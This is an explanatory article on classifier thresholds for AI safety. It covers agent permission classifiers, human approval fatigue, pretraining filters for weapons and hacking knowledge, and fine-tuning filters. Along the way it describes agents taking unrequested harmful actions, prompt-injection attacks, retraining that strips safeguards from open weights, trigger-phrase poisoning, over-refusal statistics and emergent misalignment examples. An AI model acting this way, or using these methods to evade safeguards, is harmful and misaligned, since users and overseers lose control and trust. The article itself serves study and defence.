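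Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

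The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, since they had nothing to lose if an unfamiliar environment broke. The experiment also measured only hits, not how often the same testers refused harmless requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, so 3% is a rough stand-in for the testers' false-alarm rate. Together with the 13.6% hit rate, it implies a d′ of about 0.8. If that is roughly right, the testers could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones at the speed they were reading, in addition to having a lenient threshold.

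A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Better evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely because plans come up less often than commands, or because plans give more information about what is going to happen.

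Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure, where mistakes are most severe. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review actions better than the classifier does.

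### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists call part of the problem the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target miss it much more often when it seldom appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a large example from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

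Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work.

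The cost rule recommends some of this, because rarer harm calls for a higher threshold. A reviewer who has seen 200 safe commands has some reason to expect that the next one is safe. But a miss may do enough harm to justify careful reading anyway, and people don't adjust their attention to harm they have never experienced.

People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses. This suggests that letting people undo their responses would help, though it may not be possible to undo an action such as deleting a database.

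The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier studies, such as making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. But in an experiment with 102 students, adding known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them raised the hit rate without raising false alarms. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

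One could mix fake dangerous commands into permission requests in the same way. But Becker and colleagues found that fakes mainly helped people spot targets that resembled them, so practice at spotting mass deletions might do little to help programmers notice leaked passwords. Reading a command is also a somewhat different task from searching a picture. The fakes would also give programmers more requests to review, when auto mode was meant to reduce them.

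### The stress test with 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues published an independent test with much worse results in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of system maintenance, such as deleting leftover files. In each prompt, the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. Claude took 253 actions that changed something in response. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%.

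Part of this came from auto mode's rules, which allowed 36.8% of the actions without consulting the classifier, so any dangerous action among them counted as a miss. But the classifier also did badly on the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of each, which gives a d′ of roughly zero, so no threshold could have separated dangerous actions from harmless ones.

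Ji and colleagues say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the actions were so different. This is the spectrum effect, also seen with the new sepsis model, in which error rates depend on how many of the cases are borderline. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, and give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or very unlikely to be, so the test looks excellent. It misses more pregnancies in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

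A test's measured accuracy can vary with the patients it is tested on, and the difference can change a doctor's decision. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that detects 97% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of uninfected people when researchers compare obvious hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, it detects 72% and wrongly flags 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, 78% of positive results would be correct at the first pair of rates, compared with 50% at the second.

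Test results for auto mode follow the same pattern. The miss rate is lowest where the danger is most blatant.

| Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81% |

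These tests used different versions of auto mode, so the order is only suggestive, but it has a plausible explanation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to everything Claude might delete. Ji and colleagues' test consists entirely of such cases, in which a dangerous action and a harmless one can differ only in what the user meant.

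The miss rate a team should expect depends on its own mix of dangerous actions, so neither 17% nor 81% applies directly. If a quarter of a team's dangerous actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 33% of them. Teams that give vague instructions should expect more misses than teams that name exactly what Claude may change.

More information can improve a classifier in ways that changing its threshold can't. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic did not publish the false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so some of the gain may have come from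 a lower threshold.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But its latest models had an average failure rate of 0.09% even with no permission checks, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant requests. Willison also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison would rather keep agents from being able to reach anything valuable.

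### When to ask the user

A system can also put the decision to the user, but only for some actions. This helps only if the user notices the danger. Let $r$ be the cost of interrupting somebody and $h$ the chance that they recognise a dangerous action. If they always approve harmless ones, asking is better than simply allowing the action when

$$p \ge \frac{r}{h\,C_M}$$

The first section gave the threshold as $r/C_M$ for a user who always recognises harm. If the user recognises harm 13.6% of the time, the testers' average, the threshold is about seven times as high. At 5%, the testers' rate after many requests, it is 20 times as high. Lowering the threshold produces more questions, which tires the user and makes them less likely to recognise harm (a lower $h$), so part of the benefit is lost.

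Blocking an action is often better than asking the user to approve it. If Claude can find another way with less trouble than interrupting the user would cause, it makes sense to deny the action first, as auto mode does, and involve the user only if Claude gets stuck. Asking makes more sense when there is no other way and the answer depends on something only the user knows.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model to choose between running an action, asking about it and refusing it. The model refuses whenever refusal is the most probable of the three. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of running and asking. At the main published setting, it runs the action if running has at least 68% of their combined probability, and asks if it has less.

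| Guard | Tested on | Asked when it should have run the action | Ran the action when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | Familiar services | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Safety Sentry | An email service not used in training | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Familiar services | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Familiar services | 8.3% | 27.5% |

Safety Sentry is much better than the general models on familiar services, though it had the advantage of training on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules. On the unfamiliar email service, it asked more than three times as many needless questions. Chen and colleagues chose the 68% setting using the test data, but the 65% setting they chose using separate data gave similar results.

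Chen and colleagues also found the best threshold for individual services: 78% for a password manager, 50% for a database and 38% for a ticketing system. The model therefore needed the highest confidence to act on the password manager. They defined the best threshold as the one with the smallest sum of the two error rates, which gives both errors the same weight in every service. The differences therefore reflect how the model's scores are distributed for each service, although Chen and colleagues present them as matching caution to risk. A company that considered a leaked password worse than a mislabelled ticket would have to add that weighting itself.

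Nearly half of the test actions that didn't need to be refused needed a question to the user, a far higher share than in most real work. If only one action in 100 needs a question, 500 actions would produce about 25 needless questions, at the 5.1% rate, and five useful ones. If only one in 1,000 does, about one question in 50 would be useful, and the user would soon approve actions by habit.

A few fixed rules can keep the number of questions down. Auto mode lets users name commands that always require their approval, and companies use this for rare, personal actions. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, engineering manager Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Claude may have no safer alternative to sending an email, and Magnussen can judge better than the classifier whether a colleague should receive it.

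## Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Before pretraining, a developer can run a classifier over the collection and delete every document that scores at or above a threshold. A model that wasn't trained on instructions for making a virus spread more easily can't simply reproduce them, however a user words the request. Unlike a classifier's decision to block one action, which a user can overrule, this filtering can't be reversed without training the model again.

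Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without a request classifier and retrain to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such retraining could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Those safeguards mostly suppressed knowledge that was still in the model. If filtering has kept the knowledge out, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

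### A word list and then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology related to weapons. For safety, they worked with a fairly harmless stand-in, using 24,453 research papers that came with WMDP, a public set of test questions about hazardous knowledge.

1. A general language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracts technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, then checks whether each term is relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers keep a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences are in the hazardous papers and not in general biology. This leaves 6,178 terms.
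2. A program searches every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the collection. About 92% of the main training documents pass this way.
3. ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the rest. It reads long documents in pieces, and one piece above the threshold is enough to condemn the whole document.
4. The filter deletes the condemned documents.

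This is two-stage screening with a first stage that needs very little computing, and the whole process used less than 1% as much as training did. The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. However, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, even though hazardous documents made up more than a third of the test set. Its precision would be far lower on ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

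O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 because that removed about 5% of the data for the last stage of training. If the classifier's scores are read as probabilities, this threshold implies that missing a hazardous document is 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The real ratio is probably higher, because a third of the classifier's training documents were hazardous and far fewer web pages are, which would make its scores too high for web pages.

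They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which removed only 2% of the last-stage data. The other threshold removed about 2.6 million more documents.

### What the models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with more science and question-and-answer text. The hazardous-biology scores below come from WMDP questions in two formats. One shows the model four options, and the other scores each answer separately without showing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

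| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list only | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

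Every filter brought the model down to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but the filtered models still did better than chance when the options were shown. Some of this remaining performance may be test-taking skill, even though the researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

In the final stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two filtering stages together removed 5.0%, yet the resulting biology scores are within a few points of each other. On about a thousand questions, that difference could be chance, so the stricter filter had no benefit that these tests could detect. The comparison doesn't include the model filtered at 0.5, so it doesn't show whether a looser filter would have done just as well.

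Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably isn't a benefit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that they saw no net loss outside biology.

They then attacked their own models by retraining them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

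Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

### Anthropic's threshold sweep

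*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter that Anthropic tried for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless examples, and a version of Sonnet that doesn't refuse answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones.

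They compared six ways of classifying documents, from matching the names of dangerous substances to measuring whether a document was unusually predictable to a model trained on weapons text. Sonnet, prompted with a written list of rules, had the best F1 at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the small model scanned it, and one version of the filter added Sonnet as a second step.

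The version with Sonnet performed worse. A model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to compare classifiers. It may also be simply that the second step could only put documents back, which would have added misses. The filter may then have had no effect, and the slight rise could be noise. Either way, a team that chose its filter by F1 on the synthetic test would have picked the worse one.

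Chen and colleagues tested several thresholds. For each one, they deleted every document that scored above it, pretrained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. The results form a curve much like an ROC curve, except that its axes measure what the trained model can do instead of how many documents the filter caught. These measurements are closer to what a developer cares about, but each point on the curve requires a training run.

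At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science did not fall significantly. More aggressive filtering mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology. The researchers picked this threshold after seeing the results, which tends to make a filter look better than it is. But each score has a margin of only 0.4 points, so a fall of 2.9 points is unlikely to be luck.

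Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 is not necessarily more lenient than O'Brien and colleagues' 0.0105, because the scores come from different classifiers and neither team showed that its scores were calibrated. The share of documents deleted would be a better comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

### Hacking as a skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking by removing security-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while keeping general programming data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test used to measure the effect. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

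*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts reduced a 57-point gain by 9.5 points.

The effect is somewhat larger than it looks, because allowing three attempts pushes every strong model's success rate towards 100%. If attempts were independent and K3 also had three, the success rates for a single attempt would be about 54% without the cuts, 43% with them and 13% for K3. By that measure, the cuts removed more than a quarter of the gain over K3 but left most of it.

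Part of the explanation is that the source code and the hint supply most of the facts. The model still has to read code, guess what will break it, try the guess and fix what went wrong, but any programming task teaches those skills. Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. A filter can find a document about a particular exploit, but it has no good way to score how much an ordinary debugging exercise contributes to hacking. Lowering the threshold would start deleting programming lessons long before it removed the hacking skill.

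However, the experiment doesn't directly test filtering pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have limited the model more. But K3 had all of that knowledge and solved only a third of the tasks. The rise to 81% came from later training that was supposed to contain no security data. Either general programming practice caused the rise or the filter missed a lot of security data, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing the filter's miss rate.

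AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim is modest, and a small fall in capability could meet it. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above to below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% in Moonshot's test. As with Claude Fable 5, this standard counts only added harm, so it loosens whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. Refusals offer little protection either. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits in British and American government tests.

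### Counting the misses

Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The second row of the table includes a check that rereads the flagged documents and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents deleted | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents deleted | Precision |
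|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 95,000 | 5,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| Filter and second check | 90,250 | 9,750 | 0.5 million | 15% |

A precision of 1% would make human review impractical, but nobody has to read the flagged documents here, and discarding them removes 1% of the collection. The second check saves 9.5 million harmless documents but nearly doubles the misses, with 2,000 documents saved for each additional miss. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a model can learn from a few thousand missed documents.

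How strict the filter must be depends on whether the rate or the number of misses matters. If the collection grows from one billion to ten billion documents of the same mix, the filter still misses 5% of the harmful documents, but the number it misses grows from 5,000 to 50,000. This growth matters if a model's learning depends on the number of harmful documents it reads rather than their share of its training data. In that case, the filter has to catch a larger share of them as the collection grows. Keeping the misses to 250 would require catching 99.75% of the harmful documents in a collection of one billion and 99.975% in a collection of ten billion. If its scores follow a bell curve, the same classifier would then delete about 12% of all harmless documents in the smaller collection and 31% in the larger one.

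*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents could make models of every tested size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The 250-document result may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. All 250 documents trained the model to give one simple response to one phrase, and nothing in the ordinary text trained it to respond to that phrase differently. The 5,000 documents the filter missed in the example each contain different facts in different words, and building a weapon requires many of those facts together. The risk probably depends on how many copies of each fact survive filtering.

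If ten documents contain a certain fact and the filter catches each with 95% probability, there is a 60% chance that it catches all ten. If a hundred documents contain the fact, the chance is below 1%. So a filter can remove obscure details but is very unlikely to remove anything widely repeated. Someone who needs twenty obscure details, each in ten documents, would have about a one in 90 million chance of finding them all in the filtered data.

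That calculation is too optimistic because misses cluster by format and language. Nearly all of O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to train the classifier to recognise the same facts in other formats. A filter that fails on forum posts or Russian text will let through every copy of a fact in that form.

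The retraining attack in "Deep Ignorance" is the best evidence against the idea that a fixed number of documents, such as 250, is enough to teach a model hazardous knowledge. The attack trained the filtered models on a concentrated set of hazardous text, far more than a good filter would miss, and they still resisted learning it. But training a finished model on hazardous papers is different from including them in pretraining. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a much larger model might learn from missed documents that had no effect on a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

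### The case against aggressive filtering

The ten million harmless documents in the example are only 1% of the collection, but they would tend to be about biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' word list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". If the collection had 20 million documents on biology and medicine, a filter like this could delete close to half of them.

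The obvious response is to use a better second stage. O'Brien and colleagues also filled some of the gaps left by filtering with documents that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of science in the data roughly constant. For models that stay on a company's own servers, they suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. The company could then change who has access without retraining the model.

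These are good answers for schoolwork and general science. They are less convincing for research, because neither study tested whether filtering makes a model less useful to someone designing a vaccine, and multiple-choice exams can't measure that.

Another objection is that users can put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied abstracts.

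O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the user could have run the same search. This seems only partly right, because finding a paper is often easy, and a novice may mainly need help understanding it and combining it with ten others. Filtering deliberately leaves these general skills in the model. It therefore protects best against users who don't know what to look for, and that protection weakens as models get better at searching.

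One objection to filtering is that some toxic training data can make a model's toxicity easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to correct. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity during text generation, models with about 10% 4chan text in their training data produced the least toxic writing, less toxic than that of models trained without any.

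Li and colleagues don't recommend the highest share of 4chan data they tried, 25%. The models trained on more 4chan data were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, which may explain some of their improvement in general ability. The experiment was also small by current standards. Still, O'Brien and colleagues cite other work in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training.

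O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. Rudeness requires no particular knowledge, and a model learns it from text of every kind, so deleting the rudest text mostly removes examples of what to avoid. A laboratory protocol is precise and appears in few documents, so filtering can remove it. This explanation fits both sets of results, and it would justify a much higher threshold for abusive text than for virology. The hacking result suggests that skills respond to filtering more like propensities do, since a model also learns them from text of every kind.

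Filtering out facts about dangerous viruses may also leave a model unable to recognise dangerous questions about them. A company that runs its own model can screen questions first with a separate classifier trained on unfiltered text. But someone who downloads the weights can leave that classifier out, and the model will then answer as well as it can from its limited knowledge and any documents in the prompt.

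## Filtering fine-tuning data and what the model learns from the errors

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning it, or training it further on example requests paired with the answers they want. The examples come from people, other models or old conversations, and some of the answers are bad. A developer can use a classifier to filter out the bad answers, as with pretraining data.

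Errors matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, partly because a fine-tuning set may have only 10,000 examples, whereas a pretraining collection has billions of documents. Each fine-tuning example also teaches the model how to respond. An example answer containing bad medical advice trains the model to give that advice to users, while a web page with the same advice shows the model what such pages look like.

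### What a filter leaves behind

If a share $\pi$ of the examples is bad, and the filter has a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of bad examples in the filtered set is

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are bad, and the filter has a hit rate $h$ of 90% and a false alarm rate $f$ of 10%. It deletes 450 bad examples and 950 good ones. Of the 8,600 that remain, 50 are bad, or about 0.6%. Filtering multiplies the odds that an example is bad by $(1-h)/(1-f)$, which is 1/9 here.

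False alarms hardly affect this result. If the filter deleted 30% of the good examples instead of 10%, bad examples would still make up only about 0.75% of the remaining data. A developer who looks only at the purity of the filtered data therefore has almost no reason to avoid false alarms.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to check. The filter in the example flags 1,400 items, about a third of which are bad. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take one person about 47 hours and could recover most of the 950 good ones. Checking for bad examples the filter missed is also practical, since a random sample of 500 unflagged examples should contain about three.

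### The good answers that go missing

False alarms are mostly harmless examples that look harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that guard models learn shortcuts because their training rewards only the final verdict. In one of their illustrations, the phrase "credit card details" largely determines the verdict on a harmless request, and moving the phrase within the sentence can reverse the verdict. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model, reports false alarms on educational and conversational prompts about sensitive topics. It also reports that some supposed false alarms were debatable because the benchmark had labelled questionable content as safe.

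Suppose a tenth of the safe examples are borderline in this way, and the filter deletes half of those but only 2% of the clearly safe ones. Out of 9,500 safe examples, it keeps 475 of the 950 borderline ones and 8,379 of the 8,550 clearly safe ones. The borderline share of the safe examples falls from 10% to about 5%, although the overall false-alarm rate is only 6.8%.

The model then trains on half as many helpful answers about sensitive subjects. If the set also contains 500 refusals of truly harmful requests, and the filter keeps them all because a refusal is a safe answer, refusals rise from 34% to 51% of the answers on those subjects. Refusing now looks like the usual response to a sensitive question, even though the number of refusals hasn't changed.

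### How the training mix changes refusals

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal or exaggerated safety. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. Training was only part of the cause, since removing Llama 2's standard instructions cut its full refusals to 14%.

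In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals of harmful requests. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models much safer. With 2,000, the main model treated more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest as unsafe. Its scores on standard capability tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest, which are safe but look unsafe. Filters tend to delete such examples.

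Meta added such examples for its next generation of models to reduce false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes them as prompts that closely resemble adversarial ones but come with helpful answers.

More recent experiments suggest that a few well-chosen examples do more than many generic ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and one of two sets of helpful answers. One set had about 22,000 general examples. The other had only 248, made by removing the harmful part of each harmful request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally.

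| | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused ordinary questions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Failed to refuse harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A model that refuses nearly every maths problem has been trained on unusually many refusals, so the effect is probably smaller in commercial training, but its direction is still informative. Xue and colleagues also found that refusals became less common as they reworded the harmless requests to be less like the harmful originals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar explanation: training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it represents similarly. Helpful examples from distant subjects do little to counter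 this.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) measured both kinds of error on jailbreak-style prompts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The d′ values are approximate, with a failed attack counted as a hit and a refusal of a harmless look-alike as a false alarm.

| Fine-tuning data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
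| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| Hardest attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| Hardest attacks and as many look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |
| Random attacks and as many look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse more of everything and halved its ability to tell attacks from harmless look-alikes, as measured by d′. Including look-alikes in the training data preserved most or nearly all of that ability, but even the best mix didn't raise d′ above its original value. That mix made the model safer by making it refuse more readily, much like lowering a decision threshold.

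Training on the attacks that had fooled the model most often gave better protection than training on a random selection, but it caused many more false refusals.

Filtering such data can bring back the problem the data is meant to solve. Gupta and colleagues kept a harmless look-alike prompt only if the model answered it in at least one of four attempts. This removed about 9% of the look-alikes, which were the ones the model refused most persistently and where it most needed correcting. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from which the guard model WildGuard removed everything it classified as harmful. This removes prompts that really are harmful, but also any harmless prompt that WildGuard misclassifies.

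The wording of the answers matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements with training only on the reasons for refusing. Models trained only on the reasons had fewer false refusals at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

All these researchers chose which examples to include, and none compared models trained on the same data filtered at different thresholds. The results are good evidence that missing borderline examples cause over-refusal, but we can't tell from them how many of these examples a particular filter could delete before users noticed.

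### How many bad answers are too many

A miss leaves a bad answer in the training set. Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow field can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In an example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice and then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

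Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much of a dataset has to be correct to avoid broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers, then asked it 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical replies. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. For code, even mild misalignment did not appear until 75% of the answers were insecure.

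By that standard, the filter that leaves 0.6% bad examples is more than good enough. But Wang and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a safe limit, because deliberate data poisoning can work with far smaller shares of bad data. They also found that a pattern of activity inside the models associated with toxic speech by disreputable characters had already grown substantially when 5% of the answers were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment questions.

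Those questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. But when asked to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the coding examples, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even in models trained on 5% insecure code.

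In another experiment, models were trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o answered normally if a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This matters for filtering because a classifier's misses are rarely a random sample of the bad examples. Suppose the 50 misses in the earlier example all concern one subject, which has only 200 examples in the filtered set. A quarter of the answers on that subject are then bad, even though the overall share is 0.6%. A model might learn to answer badly on that subject alone, and a general test would probably not detect it. None of these studies tested a filter's misses in this way, but the risk is a good reason to calculate the share of bad examples separately for each subject and format.

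### Correcting instead of deleting

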